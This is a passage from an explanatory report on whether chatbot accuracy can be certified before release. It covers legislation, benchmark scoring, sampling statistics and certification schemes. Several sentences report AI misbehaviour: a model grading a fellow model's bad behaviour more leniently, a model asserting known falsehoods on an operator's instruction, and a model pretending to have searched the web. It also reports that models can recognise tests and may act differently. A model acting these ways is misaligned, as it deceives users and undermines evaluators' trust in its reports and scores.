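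Those checks involved two kinds of certification. *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* (Foundation for American Innovation) explains that an auditor would certify a large developer's compliance with its chosen framework, while a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's safety practices were adequate. Lawmakers writing an accuracy law would also have to choose between certifying compliance and judging adequacy.

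The original bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes almost all factual errors. Under the definition in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the harm must come from a single incident involving certain listed dangers, and it must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's later proposal uses the same thresholds. Chatbot errors usually cause harm across many separate conversations. If a model gave slightly wrong tax advice to ten million people and each lost $200, the losses would total $2 billion but would not come from a single incident.

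A threshold based on computation is also a poor guide to accuracy. It covers the largest models, which tend to get more facts right than small ones, and could exempt a small model that invents half its references.

If one of these bills passed, it would provide qualified evaluators and legal authority to stop a release, both of which an accuracy mandate needs. The mandate would also need a definition of accuracy, a test and a pass mark, which the bills don't include. Evaluators who are good at finding bioweapons risks may also have no particular skill in checking legal citations.

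### The prospects in Congress

Earlier, in September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One proposal blocked that month would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models. Senator Mark Warner promised to keep pushing for his bill after an objection stopped it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single senator can stop a bill under the Senate's fast-track procedure, so these failures are weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone.

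The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models came out of separate talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would also create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reports that a company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. That same day, AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

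Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, and Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has already published her own principles. *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that she wants the standards institute NIST to write safety standards for frontier models, and wants government and outside groups to test continuously for catastrophic risks such as loss of control. The framework also covers the use of AI in "consequential decisions", a category based, like the EU's high-risk list, on what people use a system for.

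## Deciding what counts as accurate

None of these American or European measures sets an error rate for a general chatbot. To set one, a drafter would first have to choose what to count. People ask the same model for dates, summaries, predictions, opinions, advice, stories and pictures, and some of these can't be accurate or inaccurate.

### Which outputs can be wrong

"In what year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" has one right answer, 1911, and anyone with an encyclopedia can check it. Accuracy is easiest to certify on questions like this, although some answers change over time. An answer key that names a country's finance minister, for example, becomes wrong when someone else takes the job.

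When a model is asked to summarise a lease, the examiner checks the summary against the lease itself, so a summary can pass even if it repeats the lease's mistake about the law. A summary can also fail without containing a false statement, for example by leaving out the clause that lets the landlord double the rent.

If a model gives a 70% chance of rain in Mumbai tomorrow, a dry day doesn't prove it wrong. The examiner has to collect many such forecasts and check whether it rained about 70% of the time, as it should if the model is well calibrated. To do this before release, the examiner must either wait to see what the weather does or ask about past days, whose outcomes may be in the model's training data.

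A reply to "Was British rule good for India?" contains checkable facts about railways and famines, but the verdict depends on how one weighs them. A reply that mentioned only the railways could mislead even if every sentence were true. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement in ways that subtly legitimised conspiracy theories.

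Advice can be true but still dangerous. If a user with a fever and a stiff neck asks whether seeing a doctor can wait until Monday, the reply "most fevers pass within a few days" is correct, but the two symptoms together can mean meningitis. Examiners can grade advice against what a competent professional would have said. HealthBench, a test listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, grades 5,000 health conversations against rubrics that physicians wrote. Such rubrics measure good practice, which may mean asking another question or sending the patient to hospital.

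If a user asks for a story in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo, counting the false outcome as an error would penalise the model for following instructions.

Images vary just as much. An anatomist can check a labelled diagram of the heart for errors, but nobody can do that for a picture of a dragon flying over Paris, which has no correct version. A realistic picture of a minister taking a bribe may match the user's request exactly and still deceive people, depending on the caption someone later gives it.

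The right standard therefore depends on the prompt, and a general-purpose model receives all seven kinds. A drafter could write several standards or limit the certificate to factual questions and summaries, much as US procurement policy limits its truthfulness rule. Even then, some prompts are hard to classify. For example, a request for help with a school essay on Napoleon may call for facts, judgement and invention in one reply.

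### Answers, claims and citations

For factual prompts, the drafter next has to choose what unit examiners will mark, such as a whole answer or a single claim. Suppose a model writes a short biography of Ada Lovelace that makes ten factual claims and gets one of them, her year of birth, wrong. An examiner who marks whole answers gives it 0% because it contains an error, while one who marks single claims gives it 90%.

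An average by claim also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If one model makes one wrong claim in each of 100 such biographies, it scores 90% by claim and 0% by answer. If another gets 90 biographies entirely right and ten entirely wrong, it scores 90% by either method. Users of the first model should expect an error in every answer, while users of the second will usually get a correct answer and occasionally one that is entirely false.

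A published error rate depends on whether it counts claims or responses. AIGazine reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of claims were wrong, but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. OpenAI could truthfully have advertised either figure, although the second is about seven times the first.

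Counting by claim encourages padding. Adding ten trivial truths to the biography, such as that London is in England, would raise its score from 90% to 95% with the birth year still wrong. Examiners also have to agree on where one claim ends and the next begins. "Lovelace, an English mathematician, was born in London in 1815" could count as one claim or four.

Marking whole answers avoids both problems but penalizes long answers. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with a hundred claims has a 63% chance. A developer could pass under this rule by making its model's answers contain fewer claims.

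Neither unit distinguishes a wrong middle name from a wrong drug dose. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark that tries to make this distinction by giving no credit to work with a "material" hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. Someone then has to decide which errors are material, and a panel of three judges does the grading.

A third possible unit is the citation. The examiner checks whether the cited page exists and supports the claim. A true claim fails this check if it cites an irrelevant page, and a false claim passes if it faithfully repeats an error on the cited page.

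### Who marks the answers

Every accuracy test needs an answer key, and the key can contain errors. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, included a question only if two people independently reached the same answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a third person then answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the key 94.4% of the time. OpenAI attributed about half of the mismatches to problems with the questions and estimated that about 3% of the dataset was faulty.

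In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) rechecked the set and found incorrect labels, redundant questions and a bias towards certain topics. They produced a cleaner set of 1,000 questions and improved the instructions for the automated grader. These faults matter more as models improve. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and a regulator who required 99% would refuse to certify it.

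Agreement is lower for long answers. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested software that splits an answer into claims and searches the web to check each one. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the software correct in 76 and the humans correct in 19. Human grading therefore isn't necessarily more reliable, and a model's score could shift by many points depending on the grader.

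Many tests now use AI models as graders because people are slow and expensive. FACTS, a set of factuality tests from Google, averages the scores of several judge models to reduce bias, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behaviour more leniently when told that another Claude had produced them. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, but a certifier would still be wise not to use an applicant's model to grade itself.

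### Wrong answers and unanswered questions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, so a rule that only capped the error rate would certify it. A rule that only required a minimum share of correct answers would reward guessing, because guessing can only raise that share. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of AI models score them this way and so encourage them to bluff. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

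OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the paper, illustrates this with two models' results on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model was slightly better if only correct answers count, but it made almost three times as many errors. When the newer model answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older model.

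Current models differ in the same way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which models answer from memory, without searching the web, and lose a point for each wrong answer. On version 1.1, released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers, 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and left more than a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered.

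Artificial Analysis defines the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not correct, including blanks, so it differs from the error rate. Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of about 69%, although it got only 22% of all questions wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of any model, 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

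A regulator can balance errors against blanks by choosing how many points a wrong answer costs. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this penalty in the test's instructions. If a right answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points, a model that has a probability *p* of being right gains from answering only when

$$p - (1-p)k > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

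With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. The next table applies these penalties to the two current models. The scores are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures. A developer who knew the penalty in advance could also train a model to be more cautious.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | A model that never answers |
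|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 | 0 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 | 0 |

Fable 5.1 comes first in the top row, but in the bottom row it does much worse than a model that never answers. The right row depends on what the user is doing. Someone practising for a pub quiz loses little from a wrong guess, while a nurse checking a dose would much rather read "I don't know". A blanket mandate would have to apply the same row to both.

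### Error rates in 2026

A single model's results also vary widely between tests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 (equivalent to 57) for Mythos 5.1 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, while Fable 5.1 scored 46 on version 1.1. Most of the gap probably comes from the questions, because Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy and warned that most scores would fall. Fable's extra safeguards, which can pass a request to another model, may also have contributed.

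It is also hard to judge improvement from such scores. Mythos 5.1 declines fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is almost unchanged as a result. *Behold Mythos!* reports that *AA-Omniscience* ranked another recent model, Claude Fable 5, first for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucination.

Changing the type of question has a larger effect. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. On a multilingual test, the same model was wrong 12.1% of the time and "unsure" 55.2% of the time, so it was correct at most a third of the time. On questions built on false premises, it rejected the premise 80% of the time. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on Google's FACTS tests when it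 could search the web, 76.4% from memory and 46.1% on questions about images.

A model can score well on a test of factual recall and still assert falsehoods when the operator tells it to in instructions placed ahead of the conversation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow such instructions and assert things it had identified as false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when it judged the harm to be low.

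The largest study of AI answers about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), examined finished products. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, whose journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages. They graded more than 3,000 responses in June and July 2025. According to the EBU (2025) press release, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information. The share with any problem, including minor faults, was 81%, according to the security association ASIS.

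The same answers have a failure rate of 20%, 45% or 81%, depending on what counts as a failure. Sourcing also explains most of the difference between products. According to the full report by the EBU and BBC, Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, largely because 72% had a significant sourcing issue, while the other three assistants each had such sourcing issues in fewer than 25% of theirs. Certifying the assistants only on whether their claims were correct would have missed much of this.

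These results are a poor guide to current products because the companies have since replaced their models several times. The assistants were already improving in 2025. ASIS reports that 51% of answers had significant issues in a BBC study from February of that year, compared with 37% in the later research. Still, the EBU study's findings remained in circulation in July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated them.

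The journalists' standards also conflict with the laboratory ones on refusals to answer. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists refusing to answer a legitimate news question as a fault, alongside an over-confident tone. AA-Omniscience gives a refusal zero points, the same as a partial answer. A change that improves a model's result under one standard could therefore worsen it under the other.

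None of these figures compares chatbots with what people would otherwise use. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test that did. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. If a regulator blocked a chatbot's release because it made some errors, people might go back to a source that handles such questions worse.

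### Choosing one imperfect measure

A regulator could reply that no measure is perfect and that it only has to choose one. Fuel economy tests work this way. A car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and the maker publishes the resulting mileage. Few drivers get exactly that mileage, but buyers can compare cars because all of them are tested the same way.

This is a good argument for publishing a standard score. AA-Omniscience shows that such a score can be stable across similar questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions correlated at 0.991 with scores on the questions the company keeps secret, so a model that does well on one set almost always does well on the other. The number of questions a regulator would need for a precise result is a separate, statistical matter.

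The argument is weaker for a pass mark. A fuel economy figure mostly informs buyers, and a car that uses a lot of fuel can still be sold. Fuel consumption is also one physical quantity, so a car that uses less in the laboratory will usually use less on the road. Accuracy is less uniform. For example, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon swap places in the ranking when a test deducts points for errors. Makers also design for the test. Europe replaced its fuel test in 2017 after official figures had moved far from the fuel use drivers saw on the road. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes a related problem with AI models, that improving one quality, such as safety, can reduce another, such as accuracy.

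A certificate based on one measure would certify performance on that measure only, and the measure can be narrow. In Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, for example, about three-quarters of the answers are dates, people, numbers or places, and only 5% of the questions are about history. A clearly worded certificate might state that a model, working in English without web search, answered at least 60% of the short factual questions in a test correctly and no more than 5% wrongly. That would be useful to someone choosing a model for trivia. But a tenant who saw only the words "certified accurate" could reasonably think the certificate covered summarizing a lease, which the test did not include.

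## How much a test before release can prove

Suppose a regulator has defined accuracy and wants to certify that a model gets no more than 1% of short factual questions in English wrong. It marks each answer as right or wrong, and it trusts its markers. It can't ask every possible question, so it has to ask a sample and infer how the model would do on the rest. It can work out how large the sample must be with old and fairly simple statistics.

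### The arithmetic of a clean test

If a model has a probability *p* of getting any one question wrong, it answers all *n* independent questions correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that errs 1% of the time will therefore answer 100 questions without a mistake on 37% of attempts, so a perfect score on 100 questions proves little. It will answer 299 without a mistake on just under 5% of attempts. After 299 correct answers, either the model's error rate is below 1% or the tester has seen a result that a model with a higher error rate would produce less than once in 20 tests.

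The upper confidence bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the result at a chosen level of confidence, usually 95%. When the tester finds no errors, it is the value of *p* that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces such bounds to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Doctors call the approximation the "rule of three". *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions it among the simple rules for events not yet observed. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can claim only that the death rate is probably below about 3%.

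Each extra decimal place multiplies the work by ten. The last column of this table is calculated for a service that gives a billion answers a day.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean answers needed | Wrong answers a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 1,000 |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) arrives at the same 2,995 for software that reads amounts and identifiers from financial documents.

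Most models will make some mistakes on any sizeable test. The tester then calculates an upper bound, the error rate at which so few mistakes would turn up only 5% of the time. If a model makes ten errors in 1,000 answers, roughly the sample size of China's pre-release test, its observed error rate is 1% and the upper bound is about 1.7%. A regulator with a 1% limit could not certify that model, even though 1% is the best single estimate of its error rate.

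A small test can also fail good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the rule's limit, would answer 299 questions without a mistake only 22% of the time. If the tester asked about 1,700 questions and allowed up to ten errors, the standard of proof would be the same, but this model would pass about 77% of the time. A rule that required "no errors in 299" to save money would reject many models that met the standard.

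### Fifty subjects, twenty languages

These numbers only support a claim about the error rate across one pool of questions. A model could be wrong on 0.5% of questions overall but on 20% of those about Tamil inheritance law, because questions on that subject are too rare to raise the overall rate much. To claim an error rate below 1% for every combination of 50 subjects and 20 languages, the tester needs 299 answers with no errors in each of the 1,000 combinations, or 299,000 answers in all.

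Even this is too few if the certificate is to cover every combination at once. A model whose error rate was exactly 1% everywhere would, by luck, make no errors in the tests of about 50 of the 1,000 combinations. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% risk of being wrong among all the claims. Each combination then needs 986 correct answers in a row, which raises the total to 986,000.

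Someone has to mark the answers. For *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models' citations support their claims, two postgraduate students took about ten hours to check some 120 claims from ten answers. At an hour per answer, marking 299,000 answers would take one person about 150 years of full-time work. Short factual answers are quicker to mark, and software is quicker still. But the team's automated judge disagreed with the students' agreed verdicts on 12% of claims when deciding whether a source supported them, which is too often to establish whether a model's error rate is 1%.

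Tests before release are also likely to miss very rare failures because they cover too few conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of it appearing at all is about 10%, but on a service with a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily.

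### Prompts that resemble real use

The formula holds only under three conditions. The tester must draw prompts at random from the same mix that users will send, each result must be independent of the others, and the system must stay unchanged after the test. Developers break the last condition whenever they update a model, which raises the separate problem of recertification. The first condition also breaks when users change the mix of prompts they send, which happens even if the developer does nothing.

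Distribution shift is a difference between the prompts in a test and those that users send later. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) looked for it in WildChat, a public collection of a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They sorted the English prompts by date, user group and place, and found clear differences in all three comparisons. On one measure of overlap, where a score near 0 means two sets of texts have little in common, earlier and later prompts averaged 0.54 and prompts from different places averaged 0.05.

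To test whether differences between users' requests mattered, researchers trained small models on one group's requests and compared them with models trained on requests from the group that supplied the test. Across 192 such pairings, the mismatched models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons, which does not mean their accuracy fell by 73%. Results from models this small also provide little evidence of how a large general model would perform. The change in the prompts themselves is the more useful finding for a certifier, because prompts from one year, one country or a group of early adopters poorly represent those from another.

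Williams and colleagues tried testing on real conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They then compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools or producing banned content, with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The worst prediction was for a model using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and observed 35.2, a miss by a factor of 21.

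Most of the largest misses came from differences between the test software and the live service, which engineers can reduce. It is also uncertain how well results about misbehaviour carry over to factual errors. If they did, a predicted error rate of 1% could mean an actual rate anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. The sampling formula would not capture this uncertainty, because it accounts only for random variation in the sample.

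Outside certifiers would find the method harder to use, since only the developer has recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat prompts instead, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat prompts may still be better than ordinary test questions, which are easy to recognise, because a model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently. A detector based on GPT-5.2 flagged between 98.9% and 100% of records from ordinary evaluations as tests, often from cues such as exam-style questions, but only 5.38% of real conversations.

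Users also often leave out information that test prompts usually include. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Three older models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full written scenario. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who mostly used web searches or their own knowledge.

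In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only partial information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of all conversations, but users often failed to take up a correct suggestion. Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. A certificate for a model need not cover its users' mistakes, and newer models may ask better questions. But a health ministry that saw only the 94.9% figure would have badly misjudged what patients would learn from the models.

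### The same question in other words

Two participants in that study described nearly identical symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to the model, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Thakur, An and colleagues at IBM measured this kind of sensitivity in *The Wording Effect* (2026). They took 500 problems from each of three standard tests and had one model reword each problem in about 20 ways on average, while another checked that the right answer had not changed. They then gave all the versions to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Phi-4 got 93.4% of the school mathematics problems right in their original wording. It got every version right for only 38.2% of the problems, and at least one version right for 99.2%. In one case it correctly added up the thickness of four books, but replied that it had too little information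 when the same problem was reworded as a series of questions.

The worst-case score of 38.2% is compatible with quite good average accuracy. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each version would get all 21 versions right only 34% of the time.

One study found that accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning, according to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). But Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid marking, which rejects correct answers in unexpected words. That objection applies less to Thakur and colleagues, whose marker accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. However, Thakur and colleagues tested no model larger than 34 billion parameters and did not compare their automated markers with human ones.

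The bound can still hold for a model that is sensitive to wording if the tester samples prompts in users' own words, because the average then reflects lucky and unlucky phrasings in their natural proportions. It can fail when a few examiners write all the prompts in one tidy style, or when a tester enlarges a small set by asking each question several times. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of models that ranked genes from laboratory data, found that a model could give very stable answers to one prompt over repeated runs and quite different ones after a small change of wording. Asking 300 questions ten times each therefore provides less evidence than asking 3,000 different questions.

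### People who want a wrong answer

A test on randomly sampled prompts can miss rare failures that hostile users will search for. Suppose one prompt in 10 million makes a model state convincingly that a certain bank has collapsed. A test of 3 million random prompts would probably miss it. Someone who wants to start a run on the bank can search for that prompt and post it for others to use. The prompt would then no longer be rare, and the tester's sample would no longer represent the prompts the model receives.

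Small changes to a prompt can change how a model responds. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time when only the formatting changed.

Testers can also run hostile prompts, but the results are a poor guide to ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts based on ordinary conversations with forecasts based on prompts that had caused trouble before. For the kinds of banned content whose rate changed markedly between models, the forecasts from ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, while those from troublesome prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A certificate would need an error rate for ordinary use and a separate account of which attacks the testers tried, for how long and with what success,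 since no formula can turn that account into an error rate.

### Long conversations

People rarely stop at one question. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested models on 238 real exchanges from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. This was probably because the follow-up questions were harder, not because the model's earlier mistakes misled it. When the researchers replaced its earlier answers with the doctors' answers, the score fell further, to 50.0.

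Other studies do find that errors carry over into later turns. In HalluHard's legal, research and medical conversations, models made more unsupported claims in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In coding conversations, the rate of unsupported claims fell because the questions became narrower. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still made unsupported claims about 30% of the time, although Fan and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions.

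Models may do worse in much longer conversations. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) includes a small pilot of 40 scenarios that tested how well models held to what earlier turns had established. GPT-5.4's score fell from 96.0% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 54.0% to 32.5%. Models also do worse when users reveal a problem bit by bit. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which 15 models performed substantially worse under this condition, mainly because they guessed at missing details too early. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that access to a search tool does not remove the effect, although at least one model kept nearly all of its single-question performance.

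Testing with conversations also changes the calculation, because answers within a conversation are not independent. In Munnangi and Savage's test, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 38.6% of the time after a wrong one and 6.3% of the time after a right one. Ten answers from one conversation therefore provide less information than ten answers from ten conversations. In the extreme case, where every conversation is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 3,000 correct answers from 300 conversations count as only 300 trials. The upper bound on the error rate is then 1%, not the 0.1% the tester might have assumed.

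The tester can avoid this by counting each conversation once and passing it only if nothing in it is wrong. That makes the standard much harder to meet, as does marking whole answers instead of individual claims. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested AI agents on dialogues of three linked requests. The best agent resolved 69.6% of the requests but only 39.8% of the whole dialogues. The study used partly simulated tools and measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they got facts right.

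### Leaked questions and repeated attempts

Once a model has seen the questions, a test no longer measures how it handles new ones. If a model gets 10% of new questions wrong but learned the answers to 60% of the test during training, it will appear to have a 4% error rate. This can happen without cheating, because the training text may include any test that someone has posted on the web. A chatbot with web search could also find a published answer key during the test.

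Keeping the questions secret helps only for a while. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers, so the developer could have all of them after one attempt. Even if the developer learns only which subjects the model failed, it can work on those, and the next score will then rise by more than the model's general accuracy. The regulator therefore needs a new random sample of questions for every attempt, which adds to the cost.

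Repeated attempts spoil a test even with fresh questions. A model with an error rate of exactly 1% passes the 299-question test about 5% of the time. Over 14 attempts, the probability that it passes at least once is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

so it has slightly better than an even chance of a certificate. A developer could get much the same odds by submitting 14 slightly different versions of a bad model. If the regulator counts attempts, the cure is fairly cheap. To keep the total risk at 5% over 14 attempts, it needs 561 clean answers each time in place of 299. It does have to know about every attempt, including any that a developer makes in private on a copy of the test.

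Testers can also make this mistake on their own. If they keep asking questions until they get 299 correct answers in a row, and ignore the earlier errors, the same model is certain to pass eventually, after about 1,900 questions on average.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid however often testers check the results and whenever they decide to stop. The algorithm works like a running bet against the claim that unseen failures are still common. Each test with no new kind of failure increases the winnings, and each new kind reduces them. Testing can stop when the winnings are so large that they would rarely arise by luck.

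The method suits faults that a developer can fix by type, such as a coding agent deleting databases. It works less well for factual errors. Correcting the year a model gives for Ada Lovelace's birth doesn't correct the year it gives for anyone else's, so nearly every factual error could count as new.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose a way to turn statistical bounds into a legal certificate. Their proposal would supply the figure for acceptable risk that is missing from the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks.

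In the first stage of their scheme, a public authority sets the failure probability it will accept and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. They compare this to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. In the second stage, a tester measures the system and certifies it only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the accepted probability. Because the authority has published both parameters, anyone can repeat the test and confirm or refute the certificate.

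Levy and Perl take aviation as their model, where a critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. They add that there is no record of a commercial crash caused by a failure in software certified under the industry's standard, DO-178. That record has limits, because certifying software against a specification does not catch a bad specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, much as its specification required.

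Aircraft makers also don't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by sampling, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. They rely heavily on traceable requirements and code inspection. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a neural network's learned weights can't be inspected this way, so they use a sampling method called RoMA instead.

The tester starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, the tester records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong label. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a standard transformation, the tester can use the curve to calculate the probability that a random alteration will produce a wrong label, even if none of the copies did. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random set of images from one category, averages the results and adds a margin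 for sampling error.

Their case study is an automatic emergency braking system, whose camera network must detect pedestrians. They divide the one-in-a-billion budget among sun glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. The network is certified only if the weighted total stays within the budget. They tested no real braking system and call the case a proof of concept.

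The budget would be extremely hard to meet with gRoMA, which calculates its margin using Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality makes few assumptions, and its margins are wide as a result. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) reports a simulation with a true error rate of 10% and 200 trials, in which Hoeffding's inequality gave an average upper bound of 18.7% and the exact method gave 14.3%. gRoMA would need more than two billion billion images to bring the margin down to one in a billion at 99% confidence, the level that Levy and Perl mention. The exact formula for a test without errors would require 4.6 billion images. gRoMA also starts from correctly classified images, so it leaves out any pedestrian whom the network misses in perfect conditions.

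Even so, the approach suits a classifier that chooses from a short, fixed list of labels, such as the one in a braking camera. People can agree on whether a picture contains a pedestrian, and engineers can measure how much one image differs from another. But nobody can list all of a chatbot's possible answers, so testers cannot record the highest-scoring wrong one. A small change to a prompt can also reverse the correct answer, as when "Is this dose safe?" becomes "Is this dose unsafe?"

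Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often fail the bell-curve test when researchers add random typing errors to prompts, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The estimates can still be close. In one case the estimate was 94.44% and the true value was 94.61%, but that gap is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. Levy and Perl leave the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem, and suggest that other techniques, including conformal prediction, might extend certification to larger networks.

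Stage one does not depend on any of this. If a legislature had to publish an acceptable error rate before ordering a test, it would at least learn whether its members could agree on one.

### Proof instead of sampling

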